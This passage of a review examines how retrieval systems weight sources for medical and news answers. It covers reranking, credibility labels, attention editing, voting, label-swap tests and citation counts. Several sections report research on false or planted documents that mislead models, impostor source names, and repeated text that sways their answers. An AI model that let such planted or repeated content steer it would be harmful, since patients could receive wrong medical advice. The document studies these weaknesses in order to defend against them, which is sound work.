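Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *META-RAG*, combine more signals to rank articles from PubMed. Each article gets 1 to 7 points for its study type and up to one more for being recent, and a language model judges how rigorous its methods were. The model then marks whether each article supports or opposes each possible answer. If an article adds a lot to the disagreement, the system drops it unless its reliability score is high. Finally, the model scores how well the patients, treatment and outcomes in the study fit the person in the question. The ranking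 score is:

score = reliability² × fit

Squaring reliability makes it count for more. If one article is twice as reliable as another, the less reliable one must fit the patient four times as well to rank equally.

Patient fit, meaning how closely a study's participants resemble the patient, mattered most. An excellent trial in young men may still be a poor guide for an elderly woman with weak kidneys. On 300 medical exam questions, a small Llama model scored 44.0% with the full method, 40.0% without the reliability scores, 38.7% without the disagreement filter, and 34.7% without patient fit. With so few questions, the two smaller drops could be due to chance, but the nine-point drop without patient fit is less likely to be.

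Sun and colleagues also tested Qwen models of several sizes on 5,000 questions. The largest scored 62.1% with no retrieved articles. Adding articles in random order lowered its score to 60.3%, but ranking them raised it to 64.3%.

These methods still depend on numbers that someone chose. According to *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph* (2026), no medical system had yet learned from data how much the level of evidence should count in reranking.

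### When the search finds nothing worth ranking

Reranking can't help if the search has missed the needed passage. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 18 medical experts found that only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained any fact essential to the answer. For 31% of the 200 questions, none of the 16 passages contained one. Most of the collection was professional literature, so the problem was relevance rather than unreliable sources.

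The models also made poor use of the good passages they had. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of them and Llama-3.1-8B 27.4%. Retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o's responses that experts rated factual from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's from 39.5% to 38.5%. Its effect on completeness depended on what the search had found:

| Essential fact | Included by GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Included by Llama, without → with retrieval |
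|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

The models more often omitted a fact when the passages lacked it, even though they could have supplied it from memory. An accurate but incomplete source can therefore make an answer less complete than no source would. This is another reason to keep searching when needed facts are missing.

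Two of the errors show what source weights can and can't prevent. Asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama described the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, because the search had returned passages about the character. An allowlist of medical sites would probably have prevented this. GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used this dose to measure how the body processes the drug but didn't test its safety. The study could be entirely accurate and deserve a high prior, so source weights wouldn't prevent a model from applying it to a question it didn't address.

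Kim and colleagues then improved the search. They had the model draft an answer and search with it, then used a filter trained on the experts' labels to remove irrelevant passages. This beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models they tried. But GPT-5.4, the strongest, did best with no retrieval. On difficult published cases, ordinary retrieval lowered its score by 5.0 percentage points, and the improved version lowered it by 1.0. The researchers caution that such tests rarely involve new guidelines or a hospital's own protocols, which a model can't have learned in training.

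### Labels and altered attention

Two methods from 2024 keep all the passages and tell the model which to trust. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) puts a label of high, medium or low credibility in front of each document. The label starts from the document's relevance, drops if the document is old, and cannot exceed its source's rating. An off-topic guideline and an on-topic rumor can therefore both be labeled "low", and the model cannot tell from the label which problem a document has.

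Pan and colleagues tested the labels on news questions where three of every four documents were fake. GPT-3.5 answered 23.1% of the questions correctly without labels and 40.8% with them, but Llama 2 70B fell from 43.0% to 27.9%. Mistral 7B scored 31.5% with labels alone and 61.3% after they fine-tuned it on about 15,000 labeled examples. The training labels reflected only relevance, yet the model learned to use labels that reflected the source.

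Pan and colleagues also report that their trained model did better than other models when the system discarded low-rated documents for those models. They attribute this to useful information in the discarded documents. But only their model had the extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding documents.

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changed the model's attention instead. Attention weights determine how much each word in the context influences what the model writes next, and a model computes them in hundreds of components called heads. *CrAM* used 100 sample questions to find the heads that contributed most to wrong answers from false documents. In those heads, it multiplied the attention on each document by the document's credibility, rescaled so that the most credible document in the set got 1 and the least credible got 0.

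They compared this with simpler methods on trivia questions. The model read four Wikipedia documents and one false document, and GPT-3.5 supplied the credibility scores.

| Correct answers | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia documents only | 55.3% | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| False document added, no protection | 25.0% | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Scores written in the prompt | 29.7% | 20.5% | 49.5% |
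| Low-scoring documents excluded | 49.5% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Attention altered | 52.1% | 56.2% | 62.2% |

A single false document greatly reduced performance, and excluding low-scoring documents recovered most of the loss. Altering the model's attention added another two to five points. Excluding documents carried little risk in this test because several good documents on the same subject remained. The risk would be greater where only one source covers the question.

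The rescaling makes a source's factor depend on which other sources are retrieved. The illustrative priors for the lisinopril question are 0.98 for the official label, 0.95 for the compendium and 0.90 for Wikipedia. If the system retrieves only these three, Wikipedia gets 0 in the altered heads because its prior is the lowest, although it is right nine times out of ten. If the search also returns a forum thread with a prior of 0.60, Wikipedia's factor rises to 0.79. A fixed scale would avoid this. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a designer who rents a model through a company's interface can't use it.

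Both methods need documents that someone has already rated. A later one, *CrEst* (2025), estimates each passage's credibility from how closely it resembles the other passages retrieved with it. This removes the need for ratings, but several copies of one false claim would raise each other's estimated credibility.

### Voting over answers

In a vote, the model reads each source separately and writes one answer for each, as in Reliability-Aware RAG. A false document can then influence only its own source's answer. Deng and colleagues object that such methods must run the model several times for every question.

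Voting also loses answers that no single source contains. Suppose the label says that patients who take lisinopril and ibuprofen need kidney checks, and a hospital's protocol says how often to test patients at risk. A model that reads both can tell the patient when to have a blood test, while a model that reads them one at a time may produce two partial answers that don't match. Voting can also drop details, such as which precautions to take when the winning answer is "yes, take precautions". A system can avoid this by voting only on the disputed point and then writing the full answer from all the sources on the winning side.

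Voting, unlike ranking or altering attention, produces a margin that the system can use to detect when the evidence is too evenly balanced to support an answer. If the weights are log-odds and the sources are independent, this margin is the log-odds that the winning answer is right.

### Choosing a method

How large the margin should be depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the leading answer is right, b the benefit of giving it if it is right, and h the harm if it is wrong. If declining counts as zero, the system should answer when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × h, which is the same as:

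ln(p / (1 − p)) > ln(h / b)

The left side is the margin of the vote. For the lisinopril question, the margin is 3.89 − 0.41, or 3.48, if the label and everything that may derive from it count as one source. That is enough if a wrong answer does up to about 33 times as much harm as a right one does good. If the ratio were 100, the system would need another independent source that agrees and is right at least three-quarters of the time.

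The harm also depends on which answer is wrong. Telling a patient to get an unnecessary kidney test does little harm, but telling a patient at risk that no test is needed could do a lot. A system can recommend a precaution when the weighted evidence favors it by a small margin, but should require a large margin before saying the precaution is unnecessary.

Stakes and coverage together suggest a method:

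| | Trusted sources cover the question | Trusted sources don't cover it |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake could do serious harm | Use an allowlist and a vote among independent sources. Answer if the margin is large enough. | Extend the list to other professional sources. If they don't help, decline and refer the person to a pharmacist or doctor. |
| A mistake would do little harm | Search widely and rerank with a gentle weight. | Search widely and say what kind of source the answer comes from. |

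If the stakes are high and the margin is too small, the system should first ask for any detail about the patient that might settle the matter, such as kidney function or the organ transplanted. If the sources still disagree, it should report the conflict, say which source gives which advice, and point out the safer course until a clinician can decide. It should do this only when there are reliable sources on both sides. A forum thread that contradicts the official label doesn't make the question open, and presenting the two as rival opinions would mislead the patient.

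Declining requires the system to detect that it lacks the evidence, which is difficult. The relevance filter that Kim and colleagues trained on expert labels kept about 66% of the relevant passages, and about 59% of what it kept was relevant. If only one retrieved passage contained the answer, the filter would discard it about a third of the time, and the system would decline unnecessarily. In other cases, the filter would keep only irrelevant passages, and the system would answer when it shouldn't. For questions about doses, the system can apply a stricter check and decline unless a passage from a trusted source names the drug, gives the dose and specifies a group of patients that includes the person asking.

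## Whether the model follows the weights it is given

The model that writes the answer has source preferences from training, however the system ranks or labels its passages. When sources contradict each other, the model tends to give the answer attributed to one kind of source over another. If these preferences differ from the designer's weights, the answer may not reflect those weights.

Early work looked at the text of passages but not their sources. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models pairs of web paragraphs with opposite answers to a question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and counted how often the models gave each paragraph's answer. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone to a paragraph either made no difference or made the models less likely to give its answer. Adding an opening line that said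 the text was about the question made them substantially more likely to do so. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, were given no web addresses or dates, so the study can't show how they would treat named sources. The results suggest that a retrieval system can count relevance twice, once when it picks the passages and again when the model chooses between them.

### Which sources models favor

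Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of the source. They took 373 invented people, buildings, products and other entities, and changed one fact at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. In one pair, the tables differ only in the date of birth of a woman named Sarah Kim. Because the entities were invented, no model could have learned the right answer in training. The sources, such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", were also invented, so no real newspaper's reputation could affect the results.

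Thirteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) chose between the two answers, first with no sources and then with a source named above each table. The preference is the change in the probability of an answer:

preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources and 60% when a government agency supports A and a newspaper supports B, it favors the agency by 10 percentage points. Many models also favor the first or the second table regardless of content, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders.

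All 13 models favored a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Overall, the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individual people and social media users, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The overall order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions.

The models rarely declined to choose. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, although nothing in the tables could settle the question. A designer who wants the system to report conflicts between good sources can't count on the model to do this unprompted.

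The order is roughly what a medical designer would choose, but the preferences can be much too weak. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, favored government over social media by only 3.4 points. The illustrative priors for the lisinopril question are 0.98 for the official label and 0.60 for a forum thread. With those priors, an undecided model should move 47 points toward the label, from 50% to 97%. The comparison is loose because a civil registry isn't a drug label and larger models may have stronger preferences.

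### Repetition and popularity

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a social media answer that appeared more than once or had more than one supporter.

| How the social media answer appeared | Average change in preference | Answer favored |
|---|---|---|
| One user, same table printed twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Two users, one table each | 33.9 points | Social media |
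| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

The models responded mainly to the number of copies rather than the number of sources. They responded almost equally to a second user who agreed and to a second copy from the same user, though only the second user is new evidence. When two users agreed but their table appeared only once, the models barely responded.

This matters for retrieval because a search often returns several passages from one thread, or the same press release from several sites. A 30-point change from an even start is a shift of 1.39 in log-odds. If each independent forum thread adds 0.41, printing one post twice would have the same effect as adding three independent threads.

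Schuster and colleagues say that deleting repeated passages before the model reads them would work as a remedy in their experiment. But they point out that real-world repetition is harder to recognize, and that deleting it without regard to source would be a mistake.

Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original order of preference.

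Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to answer prompts with a repeated table as the original model did without the repetition. They used newspapers and individual people as sources in training, then tested the model on government and social media sources, with an instruction to consider credibility. When the repeated table had no source and the other came from a government agency, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government over no source. When the repeated table came from social media instead, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

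This method preserves the model's existing preferences, so it doesn't make the model follow the designer's weights. A designer could presumably train the copy to match the intended probabilities instead, but Schuster and colleagues didn't test that. Their results come from one small model choosing between tables, and may not apply to ordinary prose.

Popularity also affected the models. All 13 tended to favor newspapers with a circulation of 25,000 or more over those with 5,000 or fewer, and social media users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. The preference for higher circulation disappeared when the researchers presented the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't simply responding to large numbers.

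*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in 670,000 trials with another set of 13 models. The models' answers shifted more with a source's popularity than with its reliability, though both effects were small. A designer who has already set a prior for each source should remove follower counts and similar figures from the passages, because they can change the answer even when the designer gave popularity no weight.

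### What models say about sources

Asking a model which sources it trusts is not a reliable way to adjust the weights, because its stated preferences often differ from its behavior in strength or direction. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with behavior for 15 contrasts between sources in each of the 13 models, or 195 cases. In 139 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behavior but significantly stronger. In 38, the stated preference was significant but in the opposite direction. For example, two large models tended to choose answers attributed to younger people, but rated older people as more credible when asked.

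Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, also found that GPT-4.1-Mini's stated preferences among sources were stronger than those it showed in use. When they asked the model to rank pairs of journals and conferences by quality, the share of comparisons that each venue won had a standard deviation of 29.5 points. The standard deviation fell to 13.7 points when the model chose between papers labeled with those names.

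Wan and colleagues had already found the same problem with individual paragraphs. Models rated how convincing each paragraph was from 1 to 5, but these ratings had little relation to how often the models chose that paragraph's answer over a competing one.

### Swapping the names on the same text

Khan and colleagues tested 12 models from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. In the controlled tests, each model chose between two equivalent news stories, two equivalent research papers or two identical products, each pair labeled with different source names. A model that judged only the content would have chosen each source about half the time, but several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favored particular sources.

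Some of these preferences were sensible. In the reading-list task, models chose papers labeled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was medicine and 19% when it was computer vision. This resembles the separate priors a designer might set for different kinds of question.

The form of the name mattered too. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but only 53% under its X handle. A system that shows the model web addresses may therefore get different results from one that shows publishers' names. Khan and colleagues also warn that an impostor could exploit a model's preference for a familiar name by choosing a similar one.

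They then used real coverage of 3,855 news events. For each event, a model received one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and chose the one it judged to best meet journalistic standards. Showing the outlets' names changed the choices substantially, and most models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the names but left the articles unchanged, the choices tended to follow the names. Right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

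The preference isn't necessarily an error, because this task had no correct answer and an outlet's record is relevant to its journalistic standards. The more useful result for a designer is that telling the models to set aside preconceived notions about news sources and judge only the article had little effect on the preference, and sometimes strengthened it.

Instructions to favor something worked better than instructions to ignore something. When GPT-4.1-Nano chose between Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to decide by price. An instruction to favor drug labels over forum threads might similarly work better than one to ignore reputation. But the model still missed the cheapest seller 30% of the time, even though it was given the prices as numbers.

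### Medical claims

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether 20 models would accept false medical statements in different kinds of text. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, physicians took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one false recommendation into each. They also selected 140 false claims from online forums. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted 46.1% of the false statements in the notes and 8.9% of those from forums.

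Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributes this gap to the source, but the claims also differed. The forum posts repeated common health myths, which the models may have seen debunked in training. The inserted recommendations, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed esophagus, were new. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the source would require testing the same claim in both kinds of text.

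Another part of the study held the claim fixed and changed how the prompt introduced it. The models accepted more false statements when the prompt said that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed them. When the prompt said that many people supported the statement, acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points. Repetition had the opposite effect in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, so a model can discount a claim of popularity and still favor repeated text. The prompts also asked the models to look for faulty reasoning, which may have made them less likely to accept the statements.

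Larger models generally accepted fewer false statements. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) accepted more than 45% on average, while those with over 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%.

An authoritative name can also have opposite effects on different claims. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) reports that four models, including GPT-4o, moved further toward clearly false claims as the named source became more authoritative, with the largest shift for the World Health Organization. More authoritative sources moved the models further away from claims worded in absolute terms. A designer therefore can't assume that a source's name will have the same effect on other kinds of claims as on the kind tested.

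### Stating a source's accuracy

A designer could write each source's reliability into the prompt. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested whether small models use such figures correctly. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with four options and a hint favoring one of them. The hint should shift the log-odds of the suggested answer by the weight that Dong and colleagues use, ln(np / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the source is right and n = 3 is the number of wrong options. That weight is 3.30 for a source that is right 90% of the time, zero for one right 25% of the time, and negative for anything worse. But the two models in this test, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, moved toward the suggested answer even when the prompt said that the source was right 25% of the time, or never. Warnings not to trust a quoted passage reduced its influence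 but did not remove it. In a related test, hints attributed to the user's dog had about as much influence as those attributed to a friend.

These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may use the figures better. In the study, the average shift in log-odds was about the same for answers with any starting probability between 10% and 90%, so a designer can use this shift to compare the effect across questions with different starting probabilities.

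### A label-swap test

A builder can measure how far a model follows the intended weights by holding the text fixed and changing only the sources. For the lisinopril question, the test needs two passages of the same length and style. One says that patients who take ibuprofen with lisinopril need kidney checks, and the other says that they don't. The model then answers whether checks are needed, yes or no, under five conditions:

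1. Neither passage has a source.
2. The passage in favor of checks comes from the official label, and the one against comes from a forum thread.
3. The builder swaps the two source names.
4. The names return to their places in step 2, and the forum passage appears twice.
5. The forum passage appears once, with a note that the forum has two million members.

The builder runs each condition 200 times, half with the passages in reverse order, and counts the answers. In the table below, the intended figures follow from the illustrative weights of 3.89 for the label and 0.41 for the forum thread. The measured figures are invented.

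| Condition | Intended share of yes | Measured share of yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No sources | – | 80% |
| 2. Label says yes, forum says no | 99% | 90% |
| 3. Forum says yes, label says no | 11% | 65% |
| 4. As in 2, forum passage repeated | 99% | 60% |
| 5. As in 2, forum's size stated | 99% | 85% |

The 80% in the first row reflects what the model already knows about the two drugs. Swapping the names cancels this out. If L₂ and L₃ are the log-odds of yes in conditions 2 and 3, the difference between the weights that the model gives the two sources is:

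(L₂ − L₃) / 2 = (2.20 − 0.62) / 2 = 0.79

The intended difference is 3.89 − 0.41, or 3.48. This model favors the right source but gives it less than a quarter of the intended advantage. With 200 runs per condition, the standard error is about 0.14, so chance can't explain the shortfall.

Repeating the forum passage should not change the log-odds of "yes", but here it lowers them by 1.79, as much as four additional independent threads should. Stating the forum's size lowers them by 0.46, slightly more than one additional thread should.

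If every answer in a condition is yes, the log-odds are infinite. Guo and colleagues avoid this by adding half an answer to each count:

L = ln((yes + ½) / (no + ½))

Condition 3 attributes a false statement to the official label, so a model that resists it may be relying on what it learned in training. The mismatch between statement and source can also change how the model treats the source. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the researchers attributed it to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view. The builder should therefore repeat the test with two invented drugs. If the model then starts undecided, the intended shares for conditions 2 and 3 are 97% and 3%.

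One question isn't enough, because Guo and colleagues found that the same hint had very different effects on different questions. A few dozen would give a better average, and they should include cases where the answer shouldn't change, such as a swap between two forums with equal weights. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which source should prevail, then counting both justified and false changes of answer. If the false changes weren't counted, a model that changes its answer whenever it sees a new source name would look like one that follows the weights.

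The builder should also check answers written in the system's normal format. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses free-form answers and counts how often a model that answered correctly without a source switches to a wrong answer when a source endorses it. This test doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities, so it also works on commercial models.

If the measured difference is too small, the model may be misjudging how reliable the source is, or it may be failing to use a correct estimate. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits Ashkinaze and colleagues with separating these two problems. To find out which it is, the builder can state the priors in the prompt and run the test again. If the difference rises from 0.79 to near 3.48, the model's own estimate was the problem, and stating the priors may be enough. If it hardly changes, the system should do the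 weighting outside the model, by leaving out low-weight passages or by taking a weighted vote.

The builder should repeat the test whenever the model changes. Khan and colleagues found markedly different source preferences in two models built from the same version of Llama but trained differently afterward.

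## Whether frequently cited sources are more trustworthy

Language models tend to favor popular sources, and designers may do the same because citations are much easier to count than errors. A citation can be a link from one website to another, a reference in a research paper, or a source listed with an AI answer. Website owners, researchers and retrieval systems select sources by different criteria, so each kind of citation count must be compared with measured accuracy separately.

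### Links between websites

PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, scores a page by the links that point to it. A link counts for more if it comes from a page that has a high score and few other links. For a page p on a web of N pages:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

The sum covers every page q that links to p, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. The score equals the share of time that someone would spend on p if they clicked links at random and sometimes jumped to a random page. The score doesn't depend on what a page contains or why anyone linked to it, so a link from an article that debunks a false claim still raises the score of the page that makes the claim.

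Dong and colleagues found almost no relation between PageRank and their Knowledge-Based Trust scores across 2,000 randomly chosen websites. Of 85 sites that had high trust scores and passed a manual check, only 20 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, though all were in the bottom half for estimated accuracy.

The figures for the 85 sites and the gossip sites are weaker evidence than they seem. Dong and colleagues don't report what share of all websites has a PageRank above 0.5. If it is about a quarter, the trustworthy sites had as many links as other sites. The gossip sites came from an existing list, which probably included too many famous ones. The random sample is more informative, but its accuracy scores are estimates, and random errors in them would hide part of any real relationship. If only one website gives an answer,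 the method's basic model sets the probability of that answer equal to the website's assumed accuracy, so the estimate never moves from its starting value of 0.8. The scores for websites peak at that value, so some of them may reflect a lack of evidence.

These results give a designer no reason to raise or lower trust in a site based on how many others link to it. They cover facts such as nationalities and birthplaces, but not drug doses. Results from a commercial search engine probably already reflect popularity, so a system that uses one would count popularity twice if it also weighted sites by links.

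### References between papers

References in research papers might be a better guide, since the people who write them know the field. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, tested this on 80 papers whose findings three large projects had tried to replicate by repeating the experiments with new data. The set included 41 psychology papers, 18 economics papers and 21 papers from *Nature* and *Science*. Half of the 80 replications succeeded, meaning they found an effect in the same direction as the original with a p-value of 0.05 or less.

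By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. The gap did not close after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read a sample of later papers that cited the failed ones, and only 12% acknowledged the failure.

The press release misreported the difference as "153 times more". The statistician Andrew Gelman corrects this in an exchange with Carol Ting on his blog, also headed *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024). The paper's data include 20,252 citing papers, or about 250 for each of the 80 papers. If the two halves differ by 153 citations on average, they average roughly 330 and 177, so the papers that failed to replicate had slightly less than twice as many citations as those that replicated.

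Ting and Gelman also object to sorting papers into "replicable" and "nonreplicable" by a single p-value. A replication with a p-value of 0.06 counts as a failure even if its result is close to the original. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the size of the replicated effect instead, the relationship between replication and citations was weaker. A paper whose effect replicated at full size had about 85 fewer citations than one whose effect vanished, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

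The main result compares papers within each project, which is a more serious problem for retrieval. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that when the three projects are pooled without adjustment, papers with higher p-values in the replication have slightly fewer citations, the opposite of the main result. This is probably because papers in *Nature* and *Science* get far more citations than psychology papers and also replicated more often (62% compared with 39%). A system that ranks articles from many journals together is making the pooled comparison, where citations are weak evidence either way. Two other analyses, including Schafmeister (2021), found no difference in citations between papers that replicated and papers that didn't.

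*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about research quality in psychology and neuroscience. The safest reading is only that a high citation count is not evidence of a finding's reliability, not that it is evidence against it.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results. A commenter on Gelman's blog offers the simpler explanation that surprising results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more attention. Either way, citations would partly measure how interesting a paper is. Medicine could be different. Its most-cited works include guidelines and large reviews as well as striking single studies, and none of the three projects concentrated on medical research.

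Expert judgment predicted replication better than citation counts did. Before the replications, researchers bet on which findings would hold up, and their bets predicted the results well. The papers they doubted had more citations. DIW Berlin's *Study on the Replicability of Social Science Research* (2026) describes a larger project, SCORE, which tested 274 findings from 164 papers. About half replicated, and both human experts and AI models could partly predict which ones. The evidence therefore supports having a model judge a study's methods, as Bâra and Oprea's system does, more than it supports counting citations. SCORE's replication rate also suggests that a prior of 0.95 for anything peer-reviewed is much too high for a single finding in social science.

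Retracted papers are an exception, since they do lose citations. But a retrieval system can look up retractions and remove those papers without waiting for researchers to stop citing them.

### AI answers about health

The best-known count of citations in AI health answers comes from SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking how often AI answers mention a brand or website. For *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026), the company ran 50,807 German health searches from Berlin in December 2025 and collected the sources cited in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. YouTube came first with 20,621 of 465,823 citations, or 4.43%. NDR, a public broadcaster, was second with 3.04%, and the MSD Manuals, a medical reference, were third with 2.08%. Academic journals had 0.48%.

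Deda concludes that most AI health answers "rely heavily on YouTube, commercial websites, and multi-topic blogs". YouTube's share, about one citation in 23, doesn't justify much alarm. The types of organization that Deda considers more reliable, such as hospitals, health insurers and medical associations, received 34.45% of the citations, nearly eight times as many. YouTube is the most cited website because the citations to these organizations are spread over many sites.

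Deda sorted the sources by type and did not check whether any page was accurate. This sorting puts a university hospital's YouTube video in the less reliable group and the same hospital's web page in the more reliable one. Of the 25 most-cited videos, 24 came from medical channels, and 21 carried a statement that a licensed or trusted source had made them. But these 25 videos make up less than 1% of the YouTube links in the data and may be better than the rest. A random sample of 200 videos would have given the share from medical channels to within about 7 percentage points.

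Some of the comparisons are also unfair or wrong:

- Deda contrasts YouTube's first place in AI Overviews with its 11th place in ordinary Google results. The ordinary count leaves out the special boxes in which Google often shows videos.
- The post puts YouTube's citations at 3.5 times those of the health portal NetDoktor. Its own counts, 20,621 and 7,519, give a ratio of 2.7.
- German government institutions supposedly had only 0.39% of citations. But the post's figures for the ten most-cited sites imply that the official health portal, gesundheitsinformation.de, had about 1.25% by itself. Deda must have put it in another category.

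The low share for journals isn't necessarily a bad sign either. Most journal articles report single studies in technical language, usually in English, so a page that summarizes the research often serves a German patient better.

The remaining two-thirds of the citations could still include many poor pages. Deda wrote the post after health experts reviewing AI Overviews for The Guardian found dangerous advice, such as telling people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Such advice could come from a bad page or a misreading of a good one, and counting websites doesn't show which.

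Jacques and colleagues found a very different mix of sources in ChatGPT's answers. In January 2026 they asked it 100 common health questions, requesting sources with links each time.

| | Google AI Overviews (Deda) | ChatGPT (Jacques and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | German | English |
| Citations counted | 465,823 | 615 |
| Most-cited source | YouTube, 4.43% | Wikipedia, 10.7% |
| Journals | 0.48% | 5.7% |
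| Government | 0.74% | 19.3% |
| Types that the researchers trusted more | 34% | 76% |

Mayo Clinic (9.9%) and Cleveland Clinic (9.8%) came just behind Wikipedia, and ten organizations had more than half of all citations.

The studies disagree about which types of sources to trust. Jacques and colleagues count encyclopedias and news as established institutions but not private medical practices, and Deda does roughly the reverse. This disagreement doesn't explain the gap, because sorting the ChatGPT citations by Deda's rules removes 11.5 percentage points and adds 11.9, which leaves the total at 76%. The gap must come from other differences, such as the system, the language, or the explicit request for sources.

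The categories are also hard to apply consistently. Deda describes the MSD Manuals as evidence-based and professional-grade, while Jacques and colleagues class them as a commercial platform, along with the makers of Tylenol and Listerine. Neither study graded the sources' accuracy. The Wikipedia studies suggest that ChatGPT's most-cited source contains few errors on common conditions, but they can't show that ChatGPT cites it for that reason.

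### News sources

For news, citations can at least be compared with ratings of the outlets. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzed 366,087 citations from real conversations with 12 search models between March and May 2025, of which 9% went to news outlets. Yang rated the outlets with a composite of several databases, including NewsGuard, that covered 81% of the news citations. High-quality outlets received 96.2% of the rated news citations from OpenAI's models, 92.2% from Google's and 89.7% from Perplexity's. Even if every unrated outlet were low-quality, about three-quarters of all the news citations would have gone to high-quality ones.

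These systems rarely cited low-quality news, but the outlets they cited most were not necessarily the best. Reuters and the Associated Press together received 35% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, but the outlet that Google's models cited most, indiatimes.com, has a low rating. The ratings also have quirks, such as putting CNET in the high-quality group although Wikipedia's editors have downgraded it.

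Results from political fact-checking are similar. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested models on thousands of claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. OpenAI's search models mostly cited sites with high NewsGuard scores, and they cited PolitiFact most often. Their verdicts still weren't fully reliable. Giving GPT-4o's search version summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised its score by a further 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

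In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran more than 11,000 real queries through Google with the location set to each of 243 countries and territories. AI Overviews cited significantly fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than the ordinary results for the same queries. They also drew more on the 1,000 busiest websites, which suggests that popularity is not a good sign of credibility.

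The size of the difference is hard to judge because the paper gives the shares only in a chart. The credibility ratings come from Media Bias/Fact Check, which mainly rates news and media sites. They covered only 19% of the AI sources and 21% of the ordinary ones. Aral and colleagues also merged sources of medium credibility into the low group. But Yang describes an earlier audit by Jaidka and Furniturewala that points the same way. On more than 80,000 queries, an AI search tool returned more low-quality material than Google News did.

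These results are compatible with Yang's. For example, if 95% of the rated sources in ordinary results and 92% of those in AI answers were good, low-quality sources would be rare in AI answers but more common than in ordinary results.

### Shares that change within weeks

A source's share of citations can change much faster than its accuracy. Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025) tracked 230,000 prompts over 13 weeks. ChatGPT cited Reddit in close to 60% of its responses in early August 2025, but in only about 10% by mid-September. Wikipedia fell from roughly 55% to less than 20%. Reddit's accuracy can't have fallen that much in six weeks. A designer who had based source weights on the August figures would have had to change them completely in September, for reasons unrelated to the sources' accuracy.

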